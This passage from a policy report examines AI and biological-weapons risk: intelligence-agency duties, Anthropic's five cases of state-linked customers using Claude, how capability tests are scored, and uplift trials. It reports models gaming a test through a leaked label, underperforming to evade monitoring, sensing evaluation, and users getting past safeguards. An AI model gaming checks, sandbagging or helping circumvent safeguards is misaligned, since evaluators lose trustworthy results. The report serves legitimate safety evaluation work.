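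Cross and Carus have the better argument about intentions, and it applies to AI too, since a model can make a weapon easier to build without making any government want one. Kadlec's concern still matters for warning time, because the leaders of a country that already has the laboratories, the staff and a capable AI model could change their minds faster than an intelligence agency would notice.

### The biotechnology duties in the December 2025 law

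In the same law that closed the biosecurity center, Congress required the CIA and five other bodies to each name a senior official for biotechnology within 90 days, by mid-March 2026. The others are ODNI, the NSA, the DIA, the FBI's intelligence branches and the Energy Department's intelligence office. All six had to notify congressional committees of the appointments but did not have to announce them publicly. Each agency's head decides which biotechnology work the official coordinates, so the official's influence could vary widely between agencies.

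Congress also required the Director of National Intelligence to count exactly how many staff each agency assigns to biological weapons and, separately, to other threats from biotechnology. Without separate counts, an agency could hire experts on Chinese drug companies and claim to have strengthened its work on weapons. The director also had to plan how to declassify more intelligence on biological threats and share it with allies, companies and the rest of the government. This could eventually help AI companies, though the law does not single them out.

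The largest new piece of analysis is a National Intelligence Estimate on China's progress in biotechnology, due to committees of Congress by mid-December 2026. It may cover any related field of science or technology, which could include AI, but it doesn't have to assess weapons. The same law orders an estimate on Latin America and the rest of the Western Hemisphere, and requires a public summary of that estimate's key findings. It doesn't require a public summary of the biotechnology estimate, so outsiders may never learn what that estimate concludes.

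### Whether the CIA tests AI models

Neither Biden's 2024 memorandum, the published text of Trump's 2026 memorandum, nor the AI and biotechnology sections of the December 2025 law gives the CIA the task of testing AI models for biological risk. Congress did order the intelligence community to set standards for testing AI models that the agencies want to use themselves, on jobs such as translating documents and recognising objects in pictures, but a model could pass those tests and still be able to help someone make a weapon.

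The CIA may nevertheless run such tests in secret. It is also unknown whether the agency gives CAISI's testers intelligence about real attackers, or how many CIA analysts work on biological weapons.

Who runs the tests probably matters little, as long as the CIA tells the testers where real attackers fail. Without that information, the testers may spend months measuring AI help that no known attacker needs.

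### Anthropic's evidence from its customers

In September 2026 Anthropic published the kind of evidence that Gabbard's statement lacked. The company withheld the names of the laboratories and countries in its five cases.

| Case | Work | Link to a state | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Planned at a military institute | Safety filter blocked the requests, but Claude later helped edit related research papers |
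| 2 | Planning experiments on bird flu | No state body mentioned | Weaker models helped for several weeks |
| 3 | Grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox | State-associated laboratory | A strong model drafted it in about an hour |
| 4 | Designing molecules based on animal venoms | State-supported programme | Helped, largely without interruption |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins on a computer | National research programme | Helped, largely without interruption |

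*The New York Times* headline overstated how well the safeguards worked when it said the company had blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons. The filter stopped the original requests in the first case and kept the bird flu researcher away from the strongest models, but the other three projects went ahead until Anthropic closed the accounts. The filter was mainly meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these customers were professionals working on new compounds or on questions with obvious medical uses.

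The value of the help also varied. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher had gained little, mostly clerical help with data and some assistance in planning. Producing a complete grant application in an hour saves real time, but the result is still only a proposal. The company concluded that researchers tied to states of concern regularly get around its access rules and use its models for dual-use work. It did not present the cases as signs of an imminent attack.

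### What company logs can and cannot show about intent

A company's logs can provide unusually direct evidence of what a customer asked, how long the work went on and whether the person disguised their location. They can also reveal inconsistencies. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague in official progress reports, a detail that an intelligence officer might wait years to learn from an informant.

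Even so, the researcher may have been vague to hide a weapons project, protect a discovery from rivals or follow a secrecy rule that covered the whole institute. Disguising one's location is ambiguous too, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, and a cancer researcher there would also have to do this to use it. The company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversary states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. So a link to such an institution is a reason to look more closely, but it is very weak evidence of a weapon.

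Logs also don't show what happens outside the conversation, such as whether anyone carried out the experiment, who read the results or what a customer got from a different company's model. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations. If the scientists don't know the purpose of their work, as at Biopreparat, even a complete log will contain no trace of that purpose.

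An analyst should therefore treat a log much as the agencies should have treated Curveball's reports, as evidence that may be technically detailed and fit existing suspicions but still come from a single source whom nobody has questioned. The log is better evidence in one respect, because the company recorded the conversation directly. But the user may have lied to Claude, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's selection of cases. The company also had a policy to defend, since it was already limiting its strongest biological abilities to approved users when it concluded that this was the only safe way to offer them.

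The CIA could check a lead of this kind in ways that no company can. It could find out who pays for the laboratory and whether military officers visit, or look for an informant among the staff. Anthropic says it shared its findings in the first case with government authorities, but doesn't say which ones. The agency and the company might then disagree about when to close an account. Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026, but the operator of the service behind the first case was back within days, and the company learned more about the research by watching the new activity. An intelligence agency may want an account left open to gather more of this information, while the company has to consider that every extra week might help the customer finish the work.

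## Testing AI models and biological design tools

Logs like Anthropic's record what customers have already done with a model, so anyone deciding whether to release a model in the first place needs tests instead. Assessors can give a general-purpose model exam questions, but they have to judge a biological design tool by the sequences and numbers it produces, because it doesn't answer questions.

### Choosing harmless questions

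Testers use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, usually questions about ordinary laboratory work that calls for similar skills. The best-known set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio created with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. SecureBio describes it as 322 questions on practical problems in a virus laboratory. Its writers left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous.

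Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with its September model. Each question describes an experiment in detail, sometimes with a picture, and gives four to ten statements about it. The model must choose all the true statements and none of the false ones.

A model that can explain why a harmless culture died could probably explain why a dangerous one did. That doesn't mean it could guide someone through every stage of making a weapon, where problems come one after another and the user may not know what to ask.

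If a model's training text included the test questions, the model may have memorized the answers, which would inflate its score. Test writers therefore keep many questions private. For one OpenAI test, scientists wrote out procedures they had used themselves and changed several steps in any taken from a publication.

Tests can also leak information about their answers. In another OpenAI test, the model had to find which of five designed proteins would attach to a target, but was not told that only one would. Some unfinished versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred this from a label in the test's software that included the words "single" and "true". Knowing that exactly one of the five is right makes it possible to score about 20% by guessing, and OpenAI's threshold for concern was only 30%. Staff noticed the problem by reading records of the model's work, and OpenAI has since retired the test.

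### Getting the model's best performance

Testers who underestimate a model's abilities may approve a dangerous model. They therefore let the model reason at length, give it tools such as web search when the task requires them, and run each question several times. SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with the biology filter switched off, and ran the newer version on the virology questions at least ten times.

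Even careful tests probably underestimate what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents can do more when testers raise the usual limits on computing. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompts or further training might improve the model's performance.

Refusals are a particular problem in biology tests, because counting them as wrong answers makes a cautious model look ignorant. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which OpenAI wrote with Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific. Experts scored 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, Astra's score rose to 90%, which means it refused about 16 questions. Answering ten of those correctly would have brought it level with the experts.

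Counting refusals as correct gives an upper limit on a model's true score. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of some scores, which works well if there are few of them. But Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on one SecureBio test on human pathogens, and the few it answered may have been the easier ones.

Anthropic took a better approach by running the tests most prone to refusals on an earlier version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small share of tasks, though Anthropic doubts that this changed its conclusions. Outside testers can't make such a version of a closed model, so they depend on the company to supply one.

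Even a refusal can be unsafe. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then offered an "alternative" that solved part of it. Counting these replies as refusals makes the model seem less knowledgeable and more cautious than it is.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes models that could do this when told to, but none that had done so unprompted. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Models are also getting better at guessing when they are being tested. Anthropic's November 2026 models voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These findings don't show that a model has hidden its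 knowledge of biology, but they make a low score less reassuring than it used to be.

### Grading the answers

A computer can mark the Virology Capabilities Test because every question has a fixed set of correct statements. A test-taker who finds only four of five true statements gets no credit for that question, so those with low scores, including the experts, may still know a good deal about virology.

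Open-ended answers are closer to what people want from a chatbot, but having experts grade them is slow and expensive, so RAND tried using an AI model instead. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 11 general-purpose models answer questions and write step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques. An automated grader then scored the instructions against written criteria. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3, both from an earlier generation, scored highest.

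In preliminary checks, the automated grader applied the criteria as well as human experts did. Persaud and colleagues rightly wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. Agreement between graders shows that the automated grader can replace a person, which saves time and money. But if the criteria are poor, both will approve instructions that fail in the laboratory. Among the improvements the team said its criteria needed was better handling of the order of steps, and doing steps out of order can easily ruin an experiment.

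AISI went further by having some of the instructions carried out in a real laboratory. Its automated judges first score each set from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that something essential is missing. The laboratory tests then check these scores. They are slow, but they are the only step that can show an answer is wrong without relying on the graders' judgment.

Without such a check, automated grading can produce both false passes and false failures. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio test in which a model designs DNA orders to get past synthesis screening, after finding that the grading could reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would do nothing in a living cell.

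### The "94% of expert virologists" result

In April 2025, the paper introducing the Virology Capabilities Test reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. The 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%, although each could use the internet and answered only questions in their own speciality. On the same questions, o3 did better than 94% of the experts.

In the test, o3 could often solve practical laboratory problems that specialists with a search engine got wrong, and beginners lack much of the knowledge involved. The result did not show that o3 was a better virologist than 94% of the profession, because working virologists can also look at the cells, repeat the experiment and ask a colleague, which the test did not measure. Under the test's strict marking, o3 also got more than half of its answers wrong, and a beginner could not have told which ones. Trials with people would be needed to show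 whether beginners do better in a laboratory with such a model.

Newer models have pulled further ahead.

| Who took the test | Tester and date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 36 expert virologists (average) | SecureBio and partners, 2025 | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | SecureBio and partners, 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | SecureBio, April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct |
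| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, 2026 | 58% |

The gap between the models and the experts is far too large to be measurement error, but the gaps among the latest models could be. Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run the test. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, which reverses their order in the table.

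Scores with the same label may come from different questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the questions without pictures, on which experts scored 21.1%. It also lists 279 questions in the full test, while SecureBio and OpenAI list 322. An official comparing two companies' results should first check that both used the whole test.

Comparing models with human experts also has limits. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the virology test, so the comparison no longer distinguishes the leading models from one another. One specialist beat GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test of rare, world-class knowledge, but had answered only two questions. OpenAI's benchmark for troubleshooting unpublished procedures sets its expert baseline at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, so the baseline depends on the two or three best experts who happened to take part.

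Astra scored 48%, above that mark of 36%. But on OpenAI's test of errors in well-known published procedures, it scored 41%, below the experts' 54%, and counting refusals as correct barely raised its score. A model can therefore do better than experts on obscure problems and worse on familiar ones, which is a good reason not to summarize its ability in biology with a single score.

OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests of practical laboratory knowledge because models' scores may have reached a ceiling. A ceiling can be well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. Once models reach it, stronger and weaker models get the same score, and an assessor may wrongly conclude that progress has stopped.

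Tests with fixed questions also miss some of the help a skilled user could get from a model. Three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours talking with the two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5. Given a research aim and a set of samples, one version proposed experiments that closely matched a real follow-up study not yet published. SecureBio concluded that the model's refusals probably reduced how much it could help novices, but that its ability to help experts with planning remained a serious concern.

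### What the UK and US institutes have published

Readers can learn little from a test score unless they know how the testers got it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for companies to report what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. Governments would do well to follow the same standard, because their own published results are patchy.

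The UK has published more than the United States. When AISI published its December 2025 report, it said that it had spent its first two years sharing results mainly within government and with AI companies. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so the newest biology scores AISI has published for general-purpose models are more than a year old.

AISI asked the models more than 280 open-ended biology questions. People with doctorates or similar professional experience averaged 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. On troubleshooting, the best models scored almost 90% above the experts' average of 44%. In mid-2025, models first overtook experts at advising on photographs of laboratory work. This may matter more to a novice, who can photograph a problem without being able to describe it.

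In 2025, the models were weaker on longer tasks. They could use online databases to find the pieces of DNA needed for a design, but often failed to put them together in the right order. AI agents have improved a great deal since, so assessors should not assume that this weakness remains.

CAISI's latest published biology result concerns the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on July 8, when anyone could already download the model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but less often than other Chinese models.

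CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right, so a confident wrong answer could count as much as a useful one. The closest measure of knowledge is a public set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. Both scores are near the maximum, so the test hardly separates the models, and it has little to do with laboratory skill.

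CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, though it warned that users can remove them. Its result is therefore the minimum that a determined user could get from the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a separate evaluation by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks but refused some of CAISI's questions, probably because the two groups asked different things.

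American models vary in how often they refuse high-risk requests. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's model refused 66% of the high-risk requests and answered 99% of the safe ones correctly. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk requests, with help from filters outside the model.

AISI and CAISI have also jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, but the assessment they published in July 2026 dealt with hacking. The public record therefore contains much less information about Chinese models' biology capabilities than about their hacking capabilities.

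Testers withhold material to prevent misuse and to stop future models from learning the test. AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks because they might help someone misuse a model. CAISI also keeps its sensitive biology questions private. A list of the questions that government biologists consider most worrying is an information hazard even without the answers. For the second purpose, OpenAI and Anthropic both use unpublished laboratory results, some of which are harmless.

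Both reasons for withholding the questions are sound, but outsiders then can't judge whether the questions were good. Testers could let a few vetted outside scientists inspect the questions and publish an opinion on their quality. That would cost little and would not make the questions public.

### Giving general-purpose models design work

Companies have begun to test whether their general-purpose models can do some of what design tools do. In OpenAI's September 2026 tests, a model predicts laboratory results that scientists already have but haven't released.

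| Prediction task | Best score from GPT-6 Astra or a version with fewer refusals | Mark for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a harmless gene-therapy virus assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animal cells a non-reproducing stand-in virus can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a bacteria-infecting virus and its surroundings evolve | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |

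The model did not reach any of the four thresholds. OpenAI set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls them preliminary, and nobody has shown that danger begins at 0.60 rather than 0.50.

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 look more worrying at first. The company asked the model to analyse a set of RNA sequences, predict how others would perform and design better ones. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market, and Mythos 5.1 matched the best of them. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, notes that the task first appeared in Anthropic's published tests in May 2026. If models can match the best people so soon, the test will not stay informative for long.

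Much of the difference between the two companies' results comes from the thresholds they chose. Both used tasks from Dyno on the gene-therapy virus, and both compared their models with ESM-2, a free protein model. Anthropic's threshold was ESM-2's score, which Mythos 5.1 beat. OpenAI's was about twice ESM-2's score, which Astra did not reach. Astra still beat ESM-2 comfortably, so it would have passed a standard like Anthropic's. The companies gave their models different data and used different measures, so the scores are not comparable. An official who reads only that one model "exceeded the benchmark" and another "fell below the threshold" could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which is more capable.

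Design also involves more than prediction. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's assessment that its November 2026 model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data but rated its own ideas as newer than they were. That weakness would matter less to an expert, who could discard the bad ideas.

### Rating the design tools themselves

Assessors cannot give the Virology Capabilities Test to ESM-2 or most design tools, because these models cannot process written questions. They can still compare ESM-2 with other models on a prediction task, where the answers are numbers. Assessors also should not make a dangerous design just to see whether it works.

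Assessors can start by rating the tools on paper. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did this in 2025 in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They sorted 57 leading tools into eight groups by function, such as protein engineering. In rating each tool, they considered how far its abilities could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it. Thirteen tools, or 23%, fell into the highest category, and eight of those were fully open.

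The index is useful for deciding which tools to examine first. It doesn't measure how much any of them would help an attacker, because the ratings are expert judgements about what a tool seems able to do. The finding about openness is more certain than the finding about danger, since anyone can check whether a tool's files are available. Openness also limits what governments can do, since nobody can recall the copies of an open tool.

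Restricting access to biological design tools may be less effective than it appears, because AI agents can write software. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify design tools or build harmful ones. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether leading agents could re-create published biological tools from limited information. If they can, withholding a tool's files while publishing a full description of it protects much less than it once did, and an index of existing tools will miss the ones that agents build.

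Agents also make it harder to rate a tool separately from the model operating it. Lee and colleagues at RAND had found agents capable of the first steps, and SecureBio has a nine-part test of whether agents can take a protein design from planning to checking. GPT-5.5 refused so many of the tasks that SecureBio could conclude little about the model's limits. Testing a version without refusals would have been far more informative.

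### Microsoft's test of DNA-order screening

Assessors can also test the defences, without making anything, by checking whether a design tool can produce sequences that screening software doesn't recognise. Microsoft researchers did this in a study of redesigned toxins published in *Science* in October 2025, using openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins.

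After the researchers and the software's makers patched the screening programs, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The 3% they missed still matters, though it is much smaller than the share they missed before. The researchers left the most sensitive data out of the paper and arranged for a biosecurity organisation to release it only to approved applicants.

The team used computers to estimate which proteins would still work, and did not make any of the dangerous ones. Its results are therefore good evidence about screening, but they provide little evidence about whether the proteins could be used as weapons, because a sequence that evades screening software is no use to an attacker if the protein doesn't work. That uncertainty hardly matters to a screening company, which has to decide whether to fill an order long before anyone knows whether the product works.

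### The AI-designed viruses

In a study published in *Science* in August 2026, scientists from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and Stanford University used AI models trained on genomes to write the complete genetic code of new bacteria-infecting viruses. They then made and tested the viruses, a step that Microsoft avoided in its study. In the version that the team posted online in September 2025, 16 of roughly 300 designs worked, and some outcompeted the natural virus on which the team had modelled them.

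A success rate of about one in 19 is remarkable for a genome, though low by engineering standards, because all the genes have to work together. But the team had advantages that would not carry over to a human disease. It chose one of the smallest and best understood viruses in biology, and it could quickly see whether a design killed bacteria.

The developers had also trained the AI models without data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, which made the models much worse at designing such viruses. This protection may not last once the model files are public. In a study of open-weight protein models, AISI found in October 2026 that removing dangerous data before training was effective and did little damage to other abilities, but that further training could undo the protection.

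### Which of the National Academies' conclusions still hold

The National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025, before either of the *Science* studies. Its panel concluded that AI tools could already design fairly simple things such as proteins, including toxins. That conclusion still holds, and Microsoft's study has strengthened it by showing that AI tools can redesign such proteins on a large scale, at least as computer files.

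The panel also concluded that no existing tool could design a new virus. Taken literally, this went out of date about six months later, when the first version of the bacterial virus study appeared. The scientists arguably did not design their viruses from nothing, because they started from a natural one, but an attacker could do that too. It would be fairer to say that AI can design simple viruses that infect bacteria, but that nobody has publicly shown it designing viruses that infect people.

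The panel's explanation has held up better than its conclusion. The panel blamed a shortage of suitable data, particularly data linking a virus's genetic code to how it spreads and how much harm it does. The bacterial virus project succeeded in an area where data were plentiful and testing was easy. The panel therefore advised the government to watch for new collections of dangerous data and to reassess the risk when one appears. That is still good advice, and the AISI study strengthens the case for it, because someone with such a collection might be able to retrain an open model that its developers had made safe.

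Finally, the panel regarded physical production as a bottleneck that AI design tools did not remove. The two *Science* studies do not contradict this. Microsoft's researchers made no toxins, and the virus designers needed a skilled team and a good laboratory. But the panel was writing about design tools, and general-purpose models now also help with laboratory work. In one of SecureBio's tests, a model writes the instructions for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. GPT-5.5 did better than the typical expert, though only in a simulator.

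## Trials of whether people do better with AI help

A model may write better laboratory instructions than an expert and still not help people carry them out. Users have to ask a useful question, notice when the answer is wrong and do the work, and they can fail at any of these steps. Researchers therefore measure uplift by comparing people who attempt a task with the model to others who attempt it without.

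### How a trial measures uplift

Suppose researchers give 200 volunteers the same laboratory task. A computer randomly picks half of them to use a chatbot and the internet, and the rest use only the internet. If 30 of the chatbot users and 20 of the others finish, the uplift is 10 percentage points, and the chatbot users' completion rate is one and a half times the baseline rate.

Each part of this design rules out another explanation for the gap. If the volunteers chose their own group, those who were good with computers might pick the chatbot, and they might have done better even without it. The baseline group shows what people would have managed with the internet alone. Judges should score the work without knowing which volunteers had a chatbot, because knowing may make them too generous or too harsh. The researchers should also announce their main measure in advance, because a trial with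 20 measures will probably produce an impressive result by luck.

Officials should ask for the success rates as well as the ratio between them. A rise from 1% to 4% is a fourfold uplift, but 96 of every 100 people still fail. A rise from 50% to 70% is only a 1.4-fold uplift, but it adds 20 successes per 100 people.

### RAND's attack-planning exercise

RAND's red-team exercise was an early trial of this kind. Mouton and colleagues ran it in 2023 and published it in January 2024. They wrote four scenarios, each setting out the attacker's aim, target and resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region for its political allies, and a private military company preparing the ground for another country's conventional war.

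Three teams of three people planned an attack for each scenario. One team had only the internet. The other two each also had one of two chatbots, which RAND calls A and B so that readers don't draw conclusions about a particular product. Across the four scenarios, eight teams had a chatbot and four did not. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew chatbots well. Members could spend up to 80 hours each over seven weeks, and could not use the dark web, printed material or sources in languages other than English.

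Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then judged the written plans. They scored each plan's biology and operation separately, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). At a two-day meeting, the experts who had given a plan its lowest and highest scores explained why, and then everyone scored it again.

Mouton and colleagues combined the two marks by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan with 3 for both gets 3, while a plan with 5 for one and 1 for the other gets only 2.2. This is a sensible rule, because a plan with good biology will still fail if the operation is hopeless.

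| Scenario | Internet only | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the teams without one. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 64% of the time, so the difference was not statistically significant. No plan reached 7, the lowest score RAND counted as "satisfactory".

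Three extra teams, all with chatbots, worked on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The other team was skilled at bypassing chatbots' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. But it had started late, and only four experts marked its plan. They did not hold the group discussion that lowered the other teams' marks by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues also attributed the team's result mainly to its careful reading of published research, and concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

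The users' comments help explain the scores. Chatbot A refused so many questions that teams went back to Google. Chatbot B refused less often, but it gave answers in small pieces that needed checking. One team was pleased with chatbot B's help and then received the lowest score of the main 12, so user satisfaction is poor evidence of uplift.

### What 12 teams can show

RAND's finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a small difference, because a trial with few teams can't reliably detect one.

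Teams vary in skill, so their scores would differ even if nobody had a chatbot. Statisticians measure this variation with the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from its group's average. The more the scores vary, the larger a chatbot's effect must be for researchers to distinguish it from chance.

Researchers commonly want a test that gives a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and detects a real difference four times in five. In the usual formula, the first requirement contributes 1.96 and the second 0.84, which add up to 2.80. For eight teams against four, the smallest difference that meets both requirements is:

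2.80 × √(1/8 + 1/4) = 2.80 × 0.61 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations

The 12 scores in the table have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so 1.7 standard deviations is about 1.5 points. The exercise would have had a good chance of detecting an improvement only if a chatbot raised the average score from 3.5 to about 5. In RAND's wording, that is the difference between a plan with significant or multiple flaws and one with "several modest flaws". A smaller improvement could still matter to an attacker, but the exercise would often have missed it.

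This calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve and vary equally in both groups. It also treats the standard deviation as known, although the only estimate comes from 12 scores. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate raises the answer to about 1.9 standard deviations. If some scenarios were much harder than others, comparing teams only within the same scenario might lower it.

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1 point. By the formula, a measured gap of about 1.1 points would have been just large enough to count as significant. But if a chatbot's true effect were 1.1 points, the measured gap would reach that threshold only about half the time, because chance would lower it as often as raise it. Mouton and colleagues also estimated that detecting a gap of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. By the formula, it would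 take nearly 50 times as many, or about 580, though a gap that small would hardly matter to policy.

The scores are therefore consistent with a range of effects. The chatbots could have made plans anywhere from more than a point worse to about a point better. The scores are evidence against a very large benefit.

Mouton and colleagues found nothing in the chat logs much more useful than what was already online. The logs are arguably better evidence than the scores, and they support the conclusion about the chatbots of 2023 even though the sample was small. But that finding depends on the researchers' own judgement of what would have been useful.

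The exercise covered only planning and only 2023 models. It had other limits too, most of which Mouton and colleagues acknowledged. The players may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, and both chatbots had their safeguards on, so the results are weak evidence of what a model without safeguards could do.

### OpenAI's trial with biologists and students

Less than a week after RAND published its trial, OpenAI published a larger one of GPT-4. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and some from each group, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a research version that would answer questions the public version refused. Everyone answered written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, and OpenAI had the answers marked out of ten.

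With GPT-4, the biologists' answers were on average 0.88 points more accurate and the students' 0.25 points. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant.

The headline results were therefore much the same as RAND's, but every average rose, so the evidence pointed slightly the other way. OpenAI had also removed two of RAND's problems by testing more people and letting the biologists use a version that refused less often. Even so, if each set of 50 divided evenly, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which most researchers would call a large effect. The biologists seemed to gain more than the students, which would make sense if knowledge helps people ask better questions, but the trial was too small to establish that difference.

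### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Neither trial showed whether a chatbot could help someone with hands-on laboratory work. Most public trials of such work were tiny. In a pilot at Los Alamos, ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried a harmless task with bacteria. Those with an AI model seemed to do somewhat better, but ten people are too few to tell whether the model helped.

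Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much bigger wet-lab trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 participants, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied or worked in a biological field. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and Active Site paid them hourly, plus a bonus for completing the trial.

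A statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual filters for dangerous biology. The other group could watch videos and read forums but could not post questions. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for that group. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using AI models.

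Participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production were the core of the trial because together they resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials for different tasks were harmless and unrelated, so nobody could combine them into something dangerous.

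Active Site gave the participants goals but no instructions. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them useless for the tasks, and could try each task as often as they liked. Two couriers collected the samples from both groups and shuffled them, so the testers didn't know who had used AI. Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure before the trial began.

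| Result | With AI | Internet only | Chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 76% |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 5.9% |
| Completed the cell-culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 2.5% |

On the main measure, AI gave no detectable help. But only nine people finished the core tasks, and two more finishers in the AI group would have put that group ahead. So although the trial is much larger than RAND's, it provides almost as little evidence on its main question.

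Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. They expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, while outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The cell culture results give stronger support to the view that AI helps. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Still, the 2.5% in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. It leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, and they may have differed between the groups. It is also one of several comparisons, and the researchers tested only whether AI helped. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the percentages in the last two rows.

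The AI group also tended to make more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more of the AI group than of the other group completed each of 21 steps. The steps within a task are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a later step has completed the earlier ones. The pattern still matters, because an attacker who gets further before failing has less left to learn.

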